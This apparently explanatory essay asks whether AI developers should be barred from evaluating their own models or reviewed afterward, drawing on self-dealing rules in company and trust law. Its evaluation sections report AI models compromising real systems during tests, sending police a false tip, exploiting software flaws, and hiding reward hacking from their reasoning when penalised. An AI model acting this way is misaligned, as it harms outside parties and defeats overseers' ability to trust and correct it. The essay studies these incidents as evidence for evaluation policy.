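# Should AI developers be barred from evaluating their own models, or reviewed afterward?

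## Self-evaluation as a conflict of interest

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations matter most for frontier models, general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time, because developers use the results to decide whether one is safe to release. The company that built the model usually also designs the tests, runs them and interprets the scores. This practice, called self-evaluation, creates a conflict of interest because the developer has money at stake in the results.

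A legislature could bar developers from evaluating their own models, or it could allow it and have someone else review afterward whether the evaluation was fair. Company law has long dealt with a similar choice, since directors and dominant shareholders often make decisions that they stand to gain from. AI companies have so far mostly set their own terms, though six of them have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

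### What the tests decide

The simplest evaluations give the model a question, as a chatbot user would, and score the reply. Many earlier tests worked this way, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Current test suites are broader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers automated tasks, red teaming (in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model), and uplift trials, which measure how much the model adds to what people can do without it.

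In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. An outsider who checks that a developer ran the test it reported is verifying a claim, whereas one who runs a new test is evaluating the model.

The most visible decision a developer bases on its own evaluation results is whether to release a model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged one class of model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were adequate, and gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, Anthropic itself decided to release a public version with new safeguards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

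The results also affect which safeguards a model carries, and so who may use it and for what. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Evaluation results also matter for use inside the company, which is easy to overlook because customers never see it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an evaluation group, examines the risk from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

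Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds. Staff generally test several snapshots of a model during training, then decide on a risk level from the release candidate's results and the trend leading up to them. When it releases the model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a safety report that gives the test results, the safeguards and the reasoning behind the deployment decision. It also periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and it counts outside testers' findings as one input when it determines the risk level itself.

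A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of a known kind. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. In another test, the model had to produce DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens, which fell short of even the milder of Anthropic's two levels of concern, though Anthropic doubted that the test was a good guide to real biology. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the lower threshold, treated it as though it did, and applied real-time filters, access controls and other protections that it believes keep the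 risk low.

A model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace the world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon. No single score can establish this. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with experts in language models to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But red-teamers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and made errors that took expertise to catch. Anthropic determined, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold, and still restricted access to some biology capabilities. The determination may well be right, but Anthropic made it on mixed evidence and had the largest stake in the result.

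### A stake in the answer, control of the question

A conflict of interest exists when someone who must judge a matter has a private interest that could bias the judgement. For an AI developer, a bad finding can delay a launch, shrink the market or force the company to add filters that turn away paying customers. Brundage and colleagues call this a "structural conflict of interest" because the same company pursues capability, speed and market position while deciding when its systems are too risky to release, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Calling the conflict structural means that it does not depend on anybody's bad faith.

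A developer's stake in the result would do limited damage if someone else set the test, but the developer picks the tests, chooses the pass mark and decides which results to publish. Anthropic set the 0.80 line itself. It also recently updated the virology test with images, which reversed the order of two earlier models. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55, and Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic disclosed the change and does not consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable because all of these scores are far above the expert average. But a shift of this size could push a score of 0.81 below the 0.80 line.

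Omissions are harder to catch from outside. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema argues that the card gave little or no estimate of how far or in which direction that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the 43% figure, but readers of the card have no way to supply the missing estimate.

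The usual complaint is that AI companies grade their own homework. The Midas Project, a campaign group, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies also write the standards they are graded against. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes outside audits, similarly told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that the companies "kind of write their own rules."

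Developers keep some of this control when outsiders run the tests. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, never makes payment depend on the result, and reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 without pay and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on it. Protecting secrets and correcting errors are good reasons to review a draft, and neither arrangement is evidence that a developer softened a finding. Still, these arrangements mean that bringing in an outsider reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't end it.

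Developers also publish unfavourable findings about their own models. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. This suggests that self-evaluation is more than advertising, but outsiders cannot tell from the unfavourable findings in a report how many others the developer missed or left out.

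### The director who sells trucks to his own company

Company lawyers call the equivalent problem self-dealing. It occurs when someone who controls a company's decision stands to gain from it at the expense of others it affects. In *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008) put one hypothetical case to law firms in 102 countries. A Mr James owns 60% of a listed company, Buyer, and sits on its board. He also owns 90% of Seller, a chain of hardware shops that has closed many of its stores and has idle trucks. He proposes that Buyer purchase the trucks for cash worth 10% of Buyer's assets. Buyer may need the trucks, but it may also pay too much for them, and James is on both sides of the deal.

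Suppose James owns 60% of Buyer and 90% of Seller, and Buyer overpays Seller by $100. He loses $60 through Buyer and gains $90 through Seller, so he ends up $30 ahead, while Buyer's other shareholders lose $40. In general, an overpayment of T earns him (s − b) × T, where s is his share of Seller and b is his share of Buyer. If he owned 90% of both companies, he would have no reason to inflate the price. So someone can bear most of a loss and still profit from causing it. AI developers are in a comparable position, because a disaster caused by their model would hurt them too, through lawsuits and lost customers. The conflict of interest depends on how much of the harm would fall on everyone else, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

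James is a controller, a shareholder or manager with enough power to decide what a company does. Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the law of the US state where many large American companies are incorporated, counts anyone with a majority of the votes, or with at least a third of the votes and authority over management if that adds up to equivalent power. A controller, like a director, owes the other shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in the interest of the people whose affairs one manages, as the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) explains. James puts the loyalty part of that duty at risk. For a director, the Delaware Code treats an interest as material if it "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment", without requiring proof that it did.

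### Ban, prior approval and after-the-fact review

People often sort remedies for such conflicts into "ex ante" (before the event) and "ex post" (after it). The label "ex ante" causes confusion because it can refer to a ban or to a requirement of consent, which are very different rules.

A ban forbids the truck sale whether or not the price is fair. The old common law came close to this. Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler explain in *Finding Safe Harbor* (2020) that it made a deal in which a director had a personal interest voidable per se, meaning the conflict alone let the company undo the deal. But Djankov and colleagues write that no society finds it practical to prohibit all dealings between companies and their controllers, perhaps because many such deals make economic sense. A ban on self-evaluation in AI would take the safety assessment away from the developer, however honest, and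 give it to somebody else.

Prior approval allows the sale once James has disclosed his interest and people without such an interest have consented. In the hypothetical case, James casts the deciding vote wherever the law lets him, so a shareholder vote that includes his shares protects nobody. Under this rule, an AI developer would test its own model, give the results and supporting records to a body with no stake in the launch, and wait for that body's consent.

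After-the-fact review lets James complete the sale and leaves the other shareholders to sue. Their chances depend on who may bring a case, what they have to prove and which documents they can get. Applied to AI, this approach would let the developer test its model, decide whether to release it and do so on its own authority. A reviewer would examine whether the assessment was fair only after the public had begun using the model, and could then impose a penalty, order a correction or have the model withdrawn.

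Djankov and colleagues built a numerical index of these protections for 72 countries. Their "ex ante" score measures disclosure and approval before the deal, and their "ex post" score measures later disclosure and the ease of proving wrongdoing in court. Neither score measures a ban, so citing their results on "ex ante" control as support for barring self-evaluation is a misreading.

A legal system can also link approval to review. Under the Delaware Code, a court may not award damages because of a director's conflict of interest in a deal with the company if informed, disinterested directors approved the deal, disinterested stockholders approved it, or it was fair. Similar routes exist for a controller such as James. This version of the statute took effect on 25 March 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions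 Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). Proper consent beforehand can therefore prevent most later disputes over the conflict. Without it, a conflicted controller must satisfy entire fairness, Delaware's strictest test, which covers both the process and the price.

### Two ways to bar self-evaluation

If barring developers from evaluating their own models meant that they could not test at all, it would be a strange rule. Developers test snapshots throughout training, and they could hardly build a model or fix its faults without measuring it. Some tests would also be hard to hand to outsiders. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it adversarially to estimate the worst that a malicious user could make of it. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the method and results but not to repeat the work, arguing that such experiments need infrastructure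 and expertise not commonly available outside major AI labs. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that argument, but large experiments are expensive, and the reviewers' comments did lead to changes in the procedure.

Under a narrower bar, the developer may test as much as it likes, but its own result does not count as the official finding. Financial accounts already work like this. A listed company keeps its own books but, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) points out, does not decide whether its statements deserve a clean audit. The commentary supports a bill in Congress that would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies outside the AI companies, to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audits to complement internal safety work, not replace it. The narrower bar is the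 one worth arguing about. How strict it is depends on whether release has to wait for the outside finding. If it does, the rule works much like prior approval, but if the model can go on sale first, it is closer to review.

The comparison with company law pairs the parts as follows.

| In the truck sale | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Controller (James) | Developer |
| Outside shareholders of Buyer | The public |
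| Price of the trucks | Test result |
| Court | Reviewer |

These pairs may not match, a question taken up later. One difference is that a court can check what Buyer paid for used trucks against their market price, while a virology score has no market price to check it against.

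## Where a developer's interest can enter an evaluation

Evaluating a model takes many small decisions, most of which have several defensible options. A developer that keeps choosing the convenient option will produce a report that is misleading overall, even if every statement in it is true. This can happen in good faith, because people tend to recheck a result that would stop a launch and accept one that wouldn't, so errors in the company's favour survive longer.

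### Picking the test and the version of the model

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus could use a multiple-choice exam, a long simulated task or a laboratory trial with volunteers. Each measures something slightly different, so a model can look alarming on one and harmless on another. Mythos 5.1, for instance, exceeded Anthropic's threshold on two virology tasks but fell well short on the DNA-screening task. Developers test snapshots throughout training, so they often have a fair idea of how a model will do on each test before they settle on the official set. They can therefore come close to choosing the result when they choose the tests.

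A developer can also decide that a test doesn't apply. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later, according to The Midas Project, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI itself decided that the limit did not cover the model, because it was designed for coding. The Midas Project replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do.

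Developers also choose which version of a model to test. xAI ran every evaluation in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a "near-final release checkpoint", a copy saved shortly before the model was finished. This is sensible because testing takes time, and the difference between the two versions is probably small.

Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further tests and that these confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with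 its own model card, and The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. Google may well have tested the update properly, but for that week users could see only the older model's results.

### How hard to look

A low score on a test for dangerous abilities can mean that the model lacks them or that the testers did not try very hard to draw them out. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and it includes writing better prompts, supplying tools, and training the model to stop refusing. Developers have less incentive to do this work on such tests than on ordinary benchmarks, because another month of it costs money and any new ability it reveals would make the model look more dangerous.

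Developers sometimes admit that their tests may understate what a model can do. In its *Pilot Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, but included the caveat "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities". The caveat is candid, but readers can't quantify it. A model may also deliberately underperform if it recognises a test, a possibility that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers.

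The time limit and the number of tries also affect the result. If a task takes a skilled person a day and the testers stop the model after an hour, they have measured what it can do in an hour. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task on 22% of tries will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 92% of the time (1 − 0.78¹⁰). The developer could truthfully report either figure, but a patient criminal would get all ten tries.

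Testers may also run out of time if the launch date is fixed. Bringing in outsiders may not help, because developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments that use non-public information, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

### The limit and the number of runs

If the developer of the same model has promised to release only models that succeed less than 20% of the time, this one should fail, because its true rate is 22%. In a test of 50 tries, it passes with nine or fewer successes. The average count would be 11, but the count varies by chance, so a single honest run would clear the model nearly a third of the time (binomial probability 0.31).

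If the team runs the whole test three times and reports the lowest reading, the chance of clearing a model that should fail rises from about 0.31 to about 0.68, because the chance that all three runs reach the limit is 0.687³, or about 0.32. The published number is still a real result, and the team would probably have a decent reason for each repeat, such as a crashed server or a badly worded prompt.

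Repeating a test is good practice if every run counts, but it biases the result if the developer chooses which runs to count after seeing them. Pooling all 150 tries would lower the chance of a reading under the limit to about a quarter, and a single run of 500 tries would lower it to about 13%.

Real scores do fall this close to a limit. According to The Midas Project, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking after Grok Code Fast 1 with a MASK score of 49%, one point inside the limit. There is no evidence that xAI reran the test until it got a result it liked, but an outsider cannot tell from the score how many runs came before it.

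The same arithmetic inflates scores that a company wants to be high. Suppose a developer builds ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true benchmark score of 50 and a standard error of 3, meaning that luck typically moves a measurement about three points either way. On average, the highest of the ten measurements will be 1.54 standard errors above the true score. If the developer reports only the highest-scoring variant, the reported score will average 50 + 1.54 × 3, or about 54.6, even though that variant is no better than the other nine. If the developer tested it again, its score would probably fall back towards 50.

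A developer's interest in a particular evaluation result depends on what that result would force it to do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have meant slowing down while competitors kept building. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. In February 2026 the company dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

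The Midas Project, which reports both the remark and the change, counts the change among the industry's failures. The change may also have made Anthropic's self-evaluation somewhat more trustworthy, since a finding of danger now has milder consequences for the company. This is a problem for anyone who wants binding limits, because the more a result restricts the developer, the less sense it makes to let the developer produce it.

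### Deciding what the result means

People or models that grade answers can be biased in good faith. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post about private testing companies, describes a simulation in which two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for two such companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the experimenters trained one new model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the new models' replies to 805 queries. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred it 39.1% of the time. The experiment concerned taste, so we can infer little from the size of the gap about judgements of danger, but developers do use their own models to review their own models' behaviour.

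A developer's interest can more easily influence broader judgements about what a result means. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic at first classed the incidents as operational errors and not alignment failures, meaning that the fault lay in the set-up and not in the models' dispositions. It argued that the models had reasonably taken the real systems for simulations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments*.

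By 9 September, Anthropic was calling the models' actions "misaligned", though narrow in scope. Its researchers had edited a transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, and Anthropic reported that the model still took offensive actions. This was the company's second interpretation of the same break-ins within six weeks, and the first had been more lenient. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its interpretation publicly and releasing the transcript. If it had stopped in July, outsiders would have had little evidence with which to challenge its first interpretation.

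Developers also interpret their own rules. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model with high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. No independent body could settle the dispute before OpenAI released the model.

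Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening results can make developers look good, because a model that can scheme or hack is evidently powerful, and that companies promote such results through what they feature in their system cards. The same result also often supports opposite readings, since a worried reader can point to the model's dangerous behaviour and a relaxed one can reply that the testers prompted it. A sceptic therefore cannot correct for self-interest by assuming that every developer understates danger.

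### What to publish, and when

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which contains safety results for it, bears the date 20 August and covers versions "now available to our customers". A late report can be perfectly accurate, but it comes too late for anyone deciding whether to start using the model, and by then the company has customers who would object to a withdrawal. xAI's full safety framework had also arrived six months after the deadline the company set itself, according to The Midas Project.

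A developer can even more easily leave a result out. Google told The Midas Project that its additional tests of Deep Think had confirmed that the model was safe to launch, leaving the public to take that conclusion on trust. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding. These gaps make it hard to say how common selective reporting is. The cases here show that companies have opportunities to favor their own models and sometimes take them, but not how often. They come from a handful of companies, and several rest on the account of a campaign group that went looking for failures.

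### How well published scores hold up

Developers' reported scores look accurate where outsiders can check them. Epoch AI, a research group, compared reported scores for eight models with its own runs of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error |
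|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap by its standard error and calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. In every case, it would do so at least 32% of the time, far above the usual 5% cut-off for a significant difference. Epoch AI also looked for a subtler trick, in which the developer asks each question many times and counts the most common answer, and found no sign of it. It concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

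That conclusion is fair, but the results rule out little beyond gross exaggeration on GPQA by these companies. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers did report were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher, which could easily be luck. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, the test can only detect gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points or more, so it would usually miss the 4.6 points gained by reporting the best of ten variants. Epoch AI also cautions that it covered only one benchmark and one model per developer, and that its method would miss any bias in its own runs.

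Even a perfect match between a developer's GPQA score and an independent one would be weak evidence about the developer's safety judgements. GPQA has fixed answers, and anyone with access to the questions and the model can repeat the test, so a developer that invented a score would risk embarrassment for very little gain. Tests for dangerous abilities often use private questions, or versions of the model without the usual safeguards, which outsiders cannot obtain. Readers want to know the best the model can do on both kinds of test. The developer also wants the model to do its best on GPQA, but may be content with a lower score on a bioweapons test.

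A GPQA comparison also involves few of the choices described above. Nobody has to set a danger limit for science questions or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Epoch AI checked whether developers reported a number correctly, which is the part of an evaluation that self-interest can influence least. A company could pass that check every time and still choose an easy test or stop testing too soon.

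### What insiders can see

Developers publish some unfavourable findings that outsiders could hardly have made. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that went wrong. Google meant to penalise reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. It accidentally applied the penalty to the model's chain of thought as well, which is the reasoning the model writes out before answering.

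The run was small and fed into no production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

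An outside assessor given only the finished model and a sample of its reasoning would have seen talk of cheating drop by more than half, and might reasonably have concluded that the model had become more honest. A careful assessor could have caught the problem by also examining the solutions. But the assessor would have needed to know about the training run to see why the reasoning had become unreliable and to suspect the same fault elsewhere.

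Other developers have made the same kind of mistake. OpenAI disclosed that graders had access to the chain of thought during some training of recent models. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It was harsher on Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, though it noted that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on reading the models' reasoning.

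Anthropic made a more embarrassing disclosure on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on paid data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages, and on 18 July the model sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

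The police email about the tip went to spam. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew that the tip existed until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Nothing in the published part of the message would have pointed a detective to an AI company. Anthropic could also explain how the tip came to be sent. Its instructions had forbidden logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

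How far these disclosures went against the companies' interests is debatable. Google's faulty run had not led to a product. Anthropic itself judged that its cases had "minimal real-world impact", and it withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. But it also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which must have been inconvenient. Its decision in the spring to keep a model from the public was a bigger sacrifice, though by Leicht's argument, calling a model too dangerous to sell also helps to advertise it.

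Insiders also miss evidence. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests before disclosing three cybersecurity incidents in July. It overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access, so it missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its staff found the missing set in August while assembling files to share with METR.

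Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million selected by an automated first pass and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. Separately, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic's monitors had found misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, none of which led to a break-in to an outside system. Only Anthropic had all these records, but it found the fourth incident because it was preparing to show some of them to someone else.

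## Outright bans on conflicted conduct and their record

When only the conflicted party holds the records, a reviewer may never find out whether that party's decision was fair. Under a ban, a court or regulator has to establish only that the forbidden conduct took place, which is usually much easier than proving that someone's judgement was biased.

### How trust law's ban works

The classic example comes from trust law. A trustee manages property for others, the beneficiaries, and must act solely in their interest. If the trustee makes a deal with the trust for personal gain, a court will cancel it at a beneficiary's request without asking whether the terms were fair. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) quotes an Ohio court's 1875 explanation that judges strike down such deals "not because there is fraud, but because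 there may be fraud".

Leslie (2010), in *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves*, gives the example of a trustee who is also an accountant and hires his own firm to prepare the trust's tax returns. If he does this without permission from the beneficiaries or a court, the beneficiaries can sue him and only have to show that he was on both sides of the deal. They don't have to prove a loss, and charging the market rate is no defense. The court may remove him as trustee or make him hand over the fees. If the beneficiaries like the arrangement, they can leave it in place.

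This choice can be worth a lot of money to the beneficiaries. Suppose a trustee buys a painting from the trust for a fair price of $1 million. If he later resells it for $1.5 million, the beneficiaries can claim the $500,000 profit. If he gets only $700,000, they can let the original sale stand, and he bears the $300,000 loss. The rule deters even fair deals because no sensible trustee would accept such terms.

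The rule is weaker against a trustee who expects to escape notice, because a ban makes a case easy to win but somebody still has to discover the deal. If beneficiaries discover one secret deal in four, and the court only takes back the profit, a dishonest trustee still keeps three quarters of his gains on average. Langbein makes this point in general terms.

### Should fairness be a defence?

Langbein believes the rule made sense two centuries ago, when judges had little hope of establishing the facts. The English Court of Chancery, which developed it, questioned witnesses only once, in writing and without cross-examination. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was its only judge, and he had many other duties. Courts today can make trustees produce documents and testify at trial. Trustees must also keep proper accounts and tell beneficiaries about important transactions, so they have far fewer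 chances to hide a bad deal.

Langbein also argues that the rule can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a trust has to sell a Monet to pay its taxes, and the trustee auctions it at Sotheby's. The trustee can't safely bid, even though a winning bid would bring the trust more than anyone else had offered.

Langbein's real cases count more strongly against the rule. In *Kilmer* (1946), the executors of a New York estate had an offer for some commercial property. One of them, Ely, thought Woolworth would pay more. The others agreed to wait only if Ely promised to buy the property at the first bidder's price if both buyers dropped out. Both did, and Ely had to buy. Years later, a court cancelled the sale at the request of some beneficiaries, although the judge had no doubt that the price was fair and that everyone had acted in good faith. The judge worried that less honest executors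 would copy the arrangement.

In *Gleeson* (1955), an Illinois landowner died fifteen days before the planting season. Her trustee, who already farmed the land as her tenant, renewed his lease for a year because other tenants were hard to find at short notice. The court gave the trust his profits from the crop. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), agents of an English trust used what they had learned while working for it to buy shares that the trust had declined to buy. They then reorganised the company, which raised the value of the trust's shares, but the House of Lords still ordered them to hand over the profit on their own shares.

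Langbein would keep the presumption that a conflicted deal is invalid but let the trustee rebut it by proving that the deal was prudent and in the beneficiaries' best interest. The trustee would also have a duty to disclose the important facts in advance. A trustee who could prudently have asked a court for approval first and didn't would pay the beneficiaries' reasonable costs of challenging the deal.

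Leslie (2005), in *Trusting Trustees*, defends the ban because beneficiaries are in an unusually weak position. A shareholder who distrusts a company's managers can sell, and a falling share price warns other investors. A beneficiary usually can't leave, has no share price to watch, and may be a child. Better courts do little to help a beneficiary who never learns of a reason to sue. Leslie also values a flat rule because it makes clear to trustees that they should not do business with the trust. She thinks broad exceptions would make this less clear and weaken the habit of loyalty that keeps most trustees honest.

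One of the cases she discusses, *Anneke* (1949), shows how long a conflict can last. A Minnesota trust company bought bonds slightly below face value and sold them to a trust at face value, through a corporation with a different name. Its twice-yearly investment reports never made clear that the trustee in effect owned the seller. Regular disclosure had evidently not been enough to alert the beneficiaries, who objected about 22 years after the trust began. But this trustee would probably have lost under Langbein's rule too, because it had concealed the most important fact.

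So the two sides disagree more about disclosed deals than concealed ones. Langbein trusts courts to recognise a good deal when the trustee presents the evidence. Leslie fears that trustees who know they can defend their deals this way will make more bad ones, and that beneficiaries will miss many of these or fail to challenge them. Neither counts how often this happens.

Leslie later narrowed her position. According to *Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries* (Boxx, 2006), Leslie proposed keeping the strict rule for professional trustees but judging amateurs by their good faith, partly because most amateurs have never heard of the rule and so it can't deter them. Boxx replied that amateurs can be just as hard to monitor, for instance when a family has fallen out. She also expected professional trustees, who dislike risk, to fear having to rebut a presumption almost as much as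 a flat ban. If she is right, Langbein's reform would weaken deterrence only slightly among people with reputations to protect and access to lawyers.

Even under the strict rule, a conflicted deal is lawful if the settlor authorises it in the terms of the trust, the beneficiaries consent, or a court approves it beforehand. Langbein points out that a court asked for approval will consider whether the deal serves the beneficiaries, a question it refuses to consider afterwards. Trust law therefore works as a system of prior approval, and as a ban only when the trustee doesn't ask first.

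Legislatures have also narrowed such bans by adding exceptions, without repealing them. Most American states let banks invest trust money in mutual funds that the banks run, and Leslie reports that New York's bankers lobbied for such a law in 1992. The state's tax commissioner warned that the law could erode the rules against self-dealing, but it passed. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law for the states, keeps the flat rule for deals directly with the trustee but allows a defence when the other party is only related to the trustee. JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest* notes that under another model law, on powers of attorney, an agent who acts with care and in the client's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits.

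### How company law dropped its ban

American courts once treated company directors much like trustees. Langbein recounts that a New York court applied the trust rule to directors in 1886 and praised its "stubbornness and inflexibility". *Are Directors Trustees?* (1966), an influential history by the lawyer Harold Marsh, describes how courts then abandoned this approach. Marsh wrote that in 1880 a company or its shareholders could generally cancel any contract between the company and one of its directors, however fair it was. By 1910, a contract would stand if a disinterested majority of the board had approved it and no court found it unfair, but the company could still cancel even a fair contract if most of the board had a stake in it. By 1960, courts no longer cancelled such contracts automatically, even if every director had a stake, and reviewed their fairness instead.

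Marsh complained that judges had made this change without giving reasons for it. Later scholars have suggested some. Leslie cites Deborah DeMott's suggestion that courts may have thought their own review was more likely than a shareholder vote to catch a bad deal. A ban is also less necessary for companies than for trusts, because companies often have other directors who can judge the deal, and unhappy shareholders can sell their shares.

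In 1992, Norwood Beveridge disputed Marsh's history, arguing that American courts had not generally struck down fair contracts with directors. The dispute affects how much we can learn from the episode, because the ban was hardly tried if Beveridge was right. If Marsh was right, company law had a real ban and gave it up, though judges never spelled out why. On either account, the courts did not drop the ban because anyone had measured its effects and found that fairness review worked better.

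### Fund affiliates and executive loans

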